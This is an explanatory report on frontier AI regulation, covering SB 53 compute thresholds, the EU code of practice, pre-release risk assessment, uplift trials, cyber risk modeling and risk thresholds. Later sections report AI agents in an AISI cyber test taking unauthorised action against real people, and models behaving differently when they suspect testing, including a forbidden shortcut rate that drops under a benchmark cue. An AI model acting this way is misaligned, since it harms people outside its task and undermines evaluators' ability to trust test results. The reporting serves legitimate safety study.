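Whether this takes Anthropic outside SB 53 depends on the law's definitions, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces. A frontier model is a foundation model (roughly, a broadly trained general-purpose model) that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns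 a good score.) The total can therefore grow from one version to the next. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, so the model isn't covered. If the company later trains it with another 2 × 10^25 operations and sells the result as a new version, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is covered.

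A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, at least one frontier model. A developer that starts a run intending to pass 10^26 operations therefore qualifies before the run ends. The definition sets no time limit. The developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power, so a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's huge model doesn't qualify. The Commission's guidelines deal with the same problem by treating a company that modifies a model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

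Nesov points out that Anthropic's statement doesn't rule out that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. If either did, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. But SB 53's main duties, to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, apply only to a developer's frontier models. A Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would need neither, even if it outperformed a rival's model that needed both. Anthropic already publishes safety reports on its models, so the public would lose little for now, but the law was meant to make the public less dependent on voluntary disclosure.

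A company whose models all stay below the threshold of 10^26 operations has no duties as a frontier developer, however capable the models are and however much it earns. This gap is more serious, and better training methods will widen it. Distillation, in which a model learns from a larger "teacher" model, could widen it too, because SB 53's definition doesn't mention the computation that went into the teacher. The AI Act's recitals, by contrast, count the computation used to generate synthetic training data. A developer whose teacher model passed 10^26 would still be subject to SB 53 because of that model.

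### Why a fixed number goes out of date

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary describes critics' fear that such a threshold would catch routine development but miss smaller models made dangerous by more efficient training.

Both parts of that fear were reasonable. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review article, cites analysts at the Center for a New American Security, who projected that the cost of a 10^26 training run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. Many ordinary companies could then afford to cross a threshold that only the richest laboratories could reach before. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* explains that better software also lets developers reach the same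 capability with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year (an invented rate), a model that first took 10^26 operations to train would take about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, warned California that a fixed threshold could cover too much, too little or, at worst, both.

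The obvious remedy is to let officials change the threshold, and the AI Act gives the Commission that power. California's legislators considered giving it to the state's attorney general but removed the power from SB 53, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They instead told the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the legislature each year, starting by January 1, 2027.

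The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition will cover them, whether the definition is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two, because companies have to plan their chips and budget before training. But it is hard for outsiders to verify, as the estimates for Claude show. Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 operations would bring many efficient models back under the law. It would also cover some weaker models, but the revenue test would still exempt smaller developers from the full duties, so the downside of including too many seems modest.

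### Testing the model, or naming it

A law could decide which models to cover by testing for dangerous abilities, rather than using compute as a stand-in. SB 1047 originally tried something like this by including models of "similar general capability" to those above its compute threshold. ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) called the provision largely unintelligible because the bill defined neither the benchmark nor the degree of similarity. Better drafting could fix that, but developers still wouldn't know before training how capable a model would be, and they would have to test it to find out whether the law required testing. They might also choose test conditions that make the model look weaker.

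Kaplan discusses a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before any further training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss tracks capability more closely than compute does because it reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. But it doesn't capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at writing code, and only the developer can measure it before release.

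The compute threshold doesn't have to be perfect, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. The criteria in the Act's Annex XIII include the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results and how many businesses and people use it. A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it may argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk.

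Letting officials designate individual models is the best available way to cover a small, efficient and dangerous model. It is slow, however, because officials first have to notice the model and then defend their decision. If the developer has already published the weights, designation may come too late to matter. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes no such power. The legislature acknowledges in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but it plans to address that with another law.

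### Regulating the developer instead

A separate Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, regardless of each model's characteristics. It argues that compute thresholds will quickly go out of date and that a regulator would struggle to keep revising them. American financial supervisors and insurance regulators already oversee whole companies in industries where risky products also change quickly.

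Kaplan's figures strengthen this argument. A company that learns to train its models with a tenth of the computation will probably spend the savings on more research, so a rule based on the company's spending would still cover it. Some dangers also come more from how the company operates than from any one model. Thieves may steal model weights because security is poor throughout the company, and staff may use an unreleased system in ways that no product test would reveal.

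Regulators still need a way to measure the company's size. Revenue is easy to audit, but it misses a laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors and sells nothing. Under SB 53, that laboratory would have only the lighter duties, even if it trained the world's largest model. The law also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a fast-growing company can go for months before the full duties apply. Annual spending on AI research would be a better test. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, includes it among several criteria: a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending or in AI revenue, training runs above 10^26 operations, and more than 500 AI staff. It also requires that the company's systems have frontier capabilities. Such a list is harder to avoid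 than a single threshold, but it takes more work to apply.

The main objection is that danger doesn't always come from big companies. A small team could train a specialised biology model, or remove the safeguards from a powerful model whose weights are public. Large companies also do plenty of harmless AI work, so a rule that covered everything they built would waste effort. A company can also split itself up on paper to stay under a size threshold, although SB 53 counts the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates.

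These objections are good reasons not to use size as the only test, but they don't justify the compute threshold, which would also miss the small biology model. A sensible design would put the main duties on companies that spend heavily on frontier research, vary those duties with each model's abilities, and let officials designate the exceptions. SB 53 already partly follows this design, since a developer falls under the law because of its model, and its revenue determines how much it has to do.

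The duties could also extend beyond developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047 would have put duties on companies that supply computing power as well, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only developers. A cloud company knows which customers rent, say, 25,000 chips for six weeks, so its records could reveal a large training run by a developer unknown to regulators. Those records would also provide some of the outside verification that compute thresholds lack.

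### When a test is worth its burden

A developer covered by a law need not run every possible test on every model. Mougán and co-authors, writing in *Science* in 2026, apply the principle of proportionality to evaluation, so that the information a test provides must justify the burden it imposes.

A safety test is most useful when a plausible result would change somebody's decision. If a model is weaker in every relevant respect than one that has been public for two years without trouble, an expensive study of whether it helps amateurs make weapons will probably change nothing. The same study of a model that has just overtaken human specialists in virology could determine whether its developer releases it. Besides the fee, a test takes up scarce experts' time, delays release, and may require a company to reveal its secrets to outsiders.

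Cheap tests can help decide which models need expensive ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers release 50 covered models a year, an automated quiz on dangerous biology costs $20,000 per model, and a trial with human volunteers costs $2 million. Giving every model the trial would cost $100 million. Giving every model the quiz, and only the five highest scorers the trial, would cost $11 million. The saving is worthwhile only if the quiz rarely misses a dangerous model. Officials would have to check this by occasionally giving the trial to a model that scored below the top five.

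A compute threshold is itself a crude test of this kind. It costs almost nothing to apply, and crossing it justifies a closer look at a model, but it is a poor measure of what the model can do. A low threshold is therefore easier to defend when crossing it leads only to a notification and an inexpensive test than when it leads directly to audits and months of delay.

### Costs and small firms

Most published cost estimates concern the AI Act's high-risk systems. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra costs for certain systems. Song Tae-seop (2026), on the Korean news site WikiTree, puts the cost at about €29,300 per system per year. That is about a tenth of sales for a start-up with sales of €300,000, but about 0.01% for a company with sales of €300 million.

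In response, the EU's Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties and eased requirements for certain categories of business, White & Case report. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real, because excessive demands on high-risk systems remain and the EU has mainly given itself more time. The delay does at least let the standards bodies finish their work. Without a standard to follow, a small firm may have to pay lawyers to guess what the law requires.

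These figures are a poor guide to frontier rules, which apply to far richer companies. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* notes that SB 53 covers only a handful of companies. Suppose its duties cost a developer $3 million a year, another invented figure. That would be 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company with full duties, and about 2% of the cost of a 10^26 training run in 2024. At the price projected for 2029, it would be nearly 10% of the cost of the run. If training keeps getting cheaper, a law that relied on compute alone would gradually burden smaller developers. The revenue threshold protects them from most of that burden.

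Brookings also mentions a worry that companies will hold back to stay just below the thresholds. This seems unlikely for revenue, because few companies would turn away $20 million in sales to avoid $3 million in compliance costs. It is more plausible for compute, now that developers can build some of the best models without passing 10^26 operations.

Small firms have more reason to worry about what California does next. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that it set mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If legislators take "all" literally, even a five-person company would need independent testing, and legislators would have to scale that testing to what the company's product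 could do.

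## How is a model's risk assessed before release?

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, gives some of the most detailed official instructions for assessing a frontier model. Companies can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The chapter covers only models with systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that it would bind about 5 to 15 companies, which may explain why it requires so much. CSET thinks it goes far beyond what the industry was already doing.

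### From a list of risks to a written report

A company must fully assess a model before releasing it and run lighter checks during development. The company chooses when to run these checks, for instance each time the training compute doubles. Early checks matter because thieves or staff could misuse a model before its release.

The assessment begins with identifying the risks. Every company must consider these four:

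- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model makes it much easier to cause such harm, or makes the harm much worse.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including those that run power or water supplies.
- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone uses the model to distort what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

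The company must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These count only if they are specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread widely. A bias that much older models share would probably fail the first condition, however unfair it is, so the process leaves out much of what worries Kaminski.

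Next, the company writes scenarios that describe how the model could lead to the harm. In one, a person with no laboratory training might spend months learning from the model how to produce a dangerous virus. In another, a gang might use it to break into hospitals' computers. Testers need to know who the attacker is and what help that person lacks so they can tell which of the model's abilities matter. The chapter requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios, so a company could fail to think of a danger and never test for it. The chapter also requires some open-ended testing, which may catch what the scenarios left out.

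The company then collects evidence, some from testing the model and some from other sources, such as past incidents, published research and forecasts. It uses this evidence to estimate how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. It can express the estimate as a range of percentages and euros, but a word such as "moderate" is also enough. Allowing words is a large concession, because nobody can add up two companies' "moderate" risks or even tell whether the companies mean the same thing by the word.

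If the company decides that a risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. Otherwise it writes a model report for the AI Office. The report has to justify the decision to go ahead, describe the conditions under which that justification would fail, and compare the risk with and without safeguards. It also includes the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Random selection makes it harder for a company to show officials only its most flattering examples.

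The AI Office gets the report when the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company has acted in good faith and supplied an interim version. Officials therefore review a decision the company has already made, rather than approving the model beforehand. For its most capable models, the company must normally send an updated report at least every six months, and sooner if something undermines the original justification.

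A company can skip parts of this work for a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. The principle of proportionality also limits how much testing officials can demand. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains that a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced, so officials can't require a test if a less burdensome one would work equally well.

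### What each kind of evidence can show

The simplest dangerous-capability evaluations are quizzes, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions written by experts. In others, the model has to complete a task. Cybench contains 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws for a model to find, exploit or repair. These tests are fairly cheap, and testers can repeat them on each new model. But they measure the model on its own, so an assessor can't tell from a high virology score whether an amateur who read the answers could keep cells alive in a dish.

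A score also depends on how hard the testers try. Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability, for example by giving it more time to reason, better instructions, software tools, or further training that stops it from refusing. Suppose a model solves a task in one attempt out of ten on average. A tester who tries once will probably record a failure, while an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10). The European Commission's chapter requires testers to match the skill of the attackers in the company's scenarios and to give the model the tools that customers are likely to connect to it. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

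In expert red-teaming, specialists attack the model as an adversary would, often to get past its safeguards. If they succeed, the company learns about a particular flaw and can repair it. Failed attempts mainly show how much effort a similar attacker would need. This is useful because a safeguard that takes a skilled team a week to defeat will stop most amateurs, at least until somebody shares the method.

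Besides testing what a model can do, testers examine its tendencies, meaning what it does when it has a choice. They might give it a task that it can finish faster by cheating and record how often it cheats. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides this work into fixed tests for known problems, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which someone deliberately tries to provoke bad behaviour. Fixed tests make it easy to compare models, but they can find only the problems that somebody thought to include.

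After release, companies can learn from how people use the model. The chapter suggests collecting user reports, rewarding people who find flaws, and searching known malware for signs that the model was involved. It also says companies must give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed. Monitoring provides the best evidence of what the public does with a model, but that evidence is available only after release.

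### An uplift trial in a real laboratory

The closest an assessor can get to that evidence before release is a human-uplift trial, in which researchers give the model to some people but not others and compare how the two groups perform. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory.

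Researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no written procedures, and they had to choose their own materials. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who graded the work did not know who had used AI.

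Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have hindered people slightly or helped them a good deal. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

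The trial's main weakness is that so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. It therefore can't show that the models were harmless, though an official who read only the headline result might conclude that they were. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial, but the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance, which leaves less room to slant the result.

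In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that some participants failed because they used the wrong DNA. One popular explanation had been that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that no chatbot can teach, but in one task participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA to join, which is a computer problem rather than a manual one. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made a final attempt with the right pieces and a workable method, and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41%.

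Much of the difficulty therefore came from bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. This makes the original result much less reassuring, because it describes models that companies have since replaced. Two of the companies released new models before the trial ended.

Researchers can run trials faster if everything happens on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes such a trial. Ten people without a scientific background answered biology questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and some programming experience attempted longer coding tasks. This kind of trial is easier to repeat with each new model, but it doesn't test whether participants can handle cells in a laboratory.

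### Harm compared with what?

The trial needed the internet-only group because some novices can do the work without AI, and the models aren't responsible for their success. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds to what existing tools already allow. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for this measure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) because much of the research on the dangers of openly available models had not compared those models with older technology such as web search.

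The dispute is mostly about whether other AI models should count as existing tools. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, a company that holds its own model back protects hardly anybody and deprives its customers of something useful. But every company can make this argument about every other company. If each new model adds 10% to the risk left by the one before, no single release looks alarming, but the risk more than doubles after eight releases. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. If all developers had such a clause, the least careful developer could end up setting the standard.

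The EU's chapter partly avoids this problem. A company can treat a model as "similarly safe" to an earlier one only if the earlier one passed a full assessment itself or was on the market before the chapter came out, so the company can't chain together many small comparisons. The chapter does use other companies' models as the baseline for security. A company need not protect a model from theft if a more capable one is free to download, which is reasonable, since a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model.

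An assessor could report both the increase in risk over a world without AI and the increase over the tools available today. The first figure measures how much danger has built up, and the second measures how much this release would add. If assessors report only the second, each assessment can be accurate while total risk keeps rising.

### Putting numbers on a cyberattack

An assessor who wants more than the word "moderate" has to model the risk in detail. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did so for SaferAI, a French nonprofit. They chose nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to government hackers who steal secrets, and used the same calculation for each:

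expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the chance of success, they split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. In a ransomware attack, for example, criminals have to get into a company's network and then lock its files before they can demand payment. They must succeed at every step, so the overall chance is the product of the individual ones:

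P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of completing that step after completing the one before.

In an example with invented numbers, 100 gangs each attempt 10 attacks a year. Each attack has four steps, with chances of success of 50%, 40%, 50% and 50%, and a successful attack does $200,000 of damage. The overall chance of success is 5%, so the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the chances for the first three steps to 60%, 50% and 60%, and lets each gang attempt 15 attacks a year, the overall chance of success rises to 9% and the expected damage to $27 million a year. Together, these modest changes nearly triple the expected damage.

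Murray and colleagues based their figures for a world without AI on crime data, government reports and case studies, and had an expert review each scenario. To estimate the effect of AI, they approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to work on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The experts were asked to assume that attackers had an AI able to solve a particular benchmark task, and to estimate a new value for each factor in the calculation. There were ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert made 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. After a workshop to discuss their disagreements, the experts made their estimates again. A computer then combined the answers by repeatedly picking one expert at random and drawing values from that expert's ranges.

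Repeating this for every scenario would have taken too much of the experts' time, so the researchers also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts. On the ransomware scenario, its estimates of the chances of success were close to the humans', but its estimates of quantities such as damage were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times higher than the simulated one. The humans also disagreed widely among themselves, especially about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers. One of them gave a figure that was a third of the figure for a world without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the latter.

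Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI available in late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and a tenfold disagreement supports that advice. They also assumed that attackers have full access to the model's dangerous abilities, so a company would have to estimate separately how much its safeguards reduce the risk. The researchers had no suitable benchmark for some skills, such as deceiving people, so the experts had to extrapolate from hacking tasks.

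The method still has an advantage over a verbal rating, which can hide disagreement. Two experts might both call a risk "moderate" when one expects 50 attackers and the other 5,000. If they write down their numbers, they can see the difference and discuss which estimate is right.

### The safety case

Test results and estimates need an argument to connect them to a conclusion. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Companies in the nuclear, rail and offshore oil industries have long written safety cases. The justification in the EU's model report is similar, particularly because the company must describe what would make that justification fail.

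A safety case for a new chatbot might claim that releasing it won't materially raise the chance of a biological attack. The company could argue that the model gives novices little useful help, citing an uplift trial as evidence. If the trial found that the model helped substantially, the company would need a different argument, perhaps that its safeguards block the dangerous answers and that its staff would notice and ban anyone who got past them. It could support that argument with results from red-teaming and tests of its monitoring. But the argument works only while the company controls access to the model. If the company published the weights, users could remove the safeguards, and the company would need a new safety case.

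A safety case lets a reader see which evidence the conclusion depends on and challenge it directly. This is much harder with a 200-page report that lists every test the company ran. But the company writes the case and already knows what it wants to conclude. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI company that has spent heavily on a model has an even stronger motive to assume the model is safe. Outside reviewers with enough access and expertise can look for such assumptions.

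### Where assessments go wrong

Tests go out of date quickly. Murray and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20% of the tasks in Cybench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, solved about 60%. Once every new model solves nearly all the tasks, the benchmark can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a merely good one. A model's abilities can also grow after release, so the chapter requires a new assessment after a material change.

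A second limit is that a test can't prove that a model lacks an ability. If testers make 300 attempts to get a dangerous answer and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, and it could be higher if attackers use different methods from the testers. The chapter therefore requires a safety margin for abilities that testers failed to bring out, but lets each company decide its size.

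Realistic tests can also do harm. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents internet access during a cybersecurity test so they would have the tools a real attacker has. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), some agents used this access to take sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October 2026 it could resume most of its testing. Isolating a test from the outside world makes it safer but less realistic.

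A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) that models often write that they seem to be in a test, guess what it measures and occasionally change their behaviour. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, its results will make it look safer than it is. Monitors that read a model's reasoning and check its actions might catch some of this, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

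The evidence on whether models behave better in tests is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models trying to look good to evaluators would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was being tested had no significant effect, but telling it what the test measured had a large one, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was widest for the models that most often described the test's purpose incorrectly.

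A small experiment on a newer model, covering a single task, points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous author peralice (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. The two findings may be compatible, since the added line told the model both that it was being tested and what the test measured.

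Assessors have to compare each model's behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary use, which OpenAI has started to do. They can't just assume that every model is somewhat worse than its test results, because Hsu and Arnesen found errors in the other direction. The public can't use a model before its release, so the company has to rely on what its own staff have seen the model do, or on how much its predecessor's behavior in ordinary use differed from its test results.

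## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides?

After an assessment estimates a model's risk, somebody still has to decide whether that risk is low enough. A risk threshold is a level of estimated harm above which a regulator or company won't accept an activity. Under American aviation rules, for example, the chance of a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. A company might set one at the point where its model can guide a science graduate through making a biological weapon.

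AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, because testers can measure a model's abilities more reliably than anyone can estimate the harm that will follow. But risk also depends on other factors, such as who can use the model. Two models with the same skill in virology pose different dangers if one is open to the public and the other is available only to fifty vetted laboratories.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. The developer or regulator first decides how much added harm to tolerate. Analysts then map the steps that lead from a model's ability to the harm, much as Murray and colleagues did for ransomware. They use this map to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back within the limit. That level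 of ability becomes the capability threshold, and testers can check each new model against it without estimating the whole risk again.

This method would make a company's thresholds consistent. A company that sets its limits for hacking and biology separately may accept far more expected deaths from one than from the other without noticing. Choosing the limit in advance also makes it harder for executives to adjust it to fit the risk estimate. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely the harm was.

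### The numbers other industries use

British nuclear regulators call a plant's risk unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying per year. They call a risk below 1 in a million per year broadly acceptable. Many regulators elsewhere use 1 in a million per year as the limit for an individual.

These figures can be compared with estimates of extinction risk, because a yearly chance of human extinction is also each person's yearly chance of dying from it. The 1% that Jones assumed in his economic model is 100 times the level that British nuclear regulators call unacceptable.

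A limit on each person's risk isn't enough. If everyone on Earth faced a one-in-a-million risk of death each year, more than 8,000 people a year would die on average, possibly all in one event. Regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable yearly chances ranging from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for tunnels and fixed installations in Switzerland. An AI regulator who wanted to copy another industry's limit would have to choose among limits that differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

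The regulator would also have to decide what each limit covers. For rocket launches, American officials used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast pressure. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total almost unchanged. If an AI regulator set a separate limit for each model, the total risk it allowed would grow with every release.

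Many industries have an upper limit above which risk is unacceptable and a lower limit below which no further reduction is required. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This principle comes from Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. It typically requires an operator to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Suppose a safeguard would prevent £1 million of harm on average. The operator would probably have to install it at a cost of £2 million, even though an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject it, but could refuse at £100 million. Critics call ALARP vague and say it encourages too much caution.

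Some legal scholars propose reading the EU's AI Act through the ALARP principle, which requires risks to be made as low as reasonably practicable. Prohibited uses would correspond to unacceptable risk, high-risk systems to the middle band, and minimal-risk systems to the broadly acceptable band. Article 9(5) partly supports this reading because it requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce residual risk to an acceptable level but gives no number. A provider could use ALARP to argue that it had reduced the risk enough.

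The fit is imperfect. The same article requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, without mentioning cost, so a strict official could demand a safeguard that ALARP wouldn't require. The Act also assigns systems to tiers by their use rather than their measured risk, so a carelessly built CV-ranking program falls in the same tier as a carefully built one. And Article 9 doesn't cover general-purpose models as such. Under the EU's code of practice, the companies that make the most capable of those models judge for themselves whether the risk is acceptable.

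### A worked example

In this invented example, five groups a year attempt a biological attack. Each has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 3% chance with the help of a new model. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.05 a year to 0.15, so the model adds 0.10. If the regulator tolerates an addition of 0.01, safeguards must remove nine-tenths of the added risk:

share to remove = 1 − tolerated addition / (groups × rise in each group's chance)

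= 1 − 0.01 / (5 × 0.02) = 0.9

The capability threshold follows from the same numbers. An addition of 0.01, divided among five groups, allows each group's chance to rise by 0.2 percentage points, from 1% to 1.2%. The developer would set the threshold at the level of ability where an unprotected model gives that much help.

The answer changes a good deal if one of the inputs is wrong by a factor of ten:

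| Input | Attacks added per year without safeguards | Share that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.10 | 90% |
| 50 groups a year, not 5 | 1.0 | 99% |
| One group every two years | 0.01 | None |
| Chance of success rises to 21%, not 3% | 1.0 | 99% |
| Chance of success rises to only 1.2% | 0.01 | None |
| 50 groups, and a rise to 21% | 10 | 99.9% |

Moving from 90% to 99% cuts the allowed risk to a tenth. If the safeguard is a filter and risk is proportional to what gets through, the filter is allowed to miss only one dangerous request in a hundred, rather than one in ten.

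An error in the 1% baseline may matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on how the model helps attackers. An assessor therefore has to understand how the model helps as well as how much. Suppose that each group's true chance without AI is 0.1%. If the model still raises it to 3%, because the model supplies nearly everything the attackers lack, the required share rises only to 93%. If the model instead triples whatever chance they started with, it raises 0.1% to 0.3%, and no safeguards are needed.

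The amount of added risk a regulator will tolerate influences the decision as much as the facts do, so two regulators who agreed on all the evidence could still reach opposite decisions about the same model. A regulator who accepted 0.1 extra attacks a year would require no safeguards, while one who accepted 0.001 would require safeguards that were 99% effective.

### Can anyone know the probability?

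Many people object that nobody can know the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Koessler and colleagues accept that this is the main weakness of risk thresholds. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on possible attackers. A company that must stay below a threshold also has a reason to produce a low estimate.

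They reply that a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes that level down. In the earlier example of a model with safeguards, release was worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe was below 0.85%. Executives who approve such a release because they expect it to do more good than harm are acting as if they believed the chance was below 0.85%, and those who hold the model back because of the danger are acting as if it were higher.

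This is a good answer to people who want to avoid estimates, but it doesn't make the estimates better. A number can also make a guess look like a measurement, although others can at least challenge a written figure.

Aviation engineers can't directly observe a rate of one failure per billion flight hours either, since a single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to complete that many. They calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts they can test, much as AI assessors estimate the likelihood of an attack from the likelihood of each step. But the AI figures deserve less trust, because attackers deliberately look for ways around safeguards.

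In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build, test and safeguard their models. He has a point, and it means that a company can know that a safeguard reduces the danger without knowing how large the danger was. But it needs some estimate of the original danger to know whether the reduction is enough.

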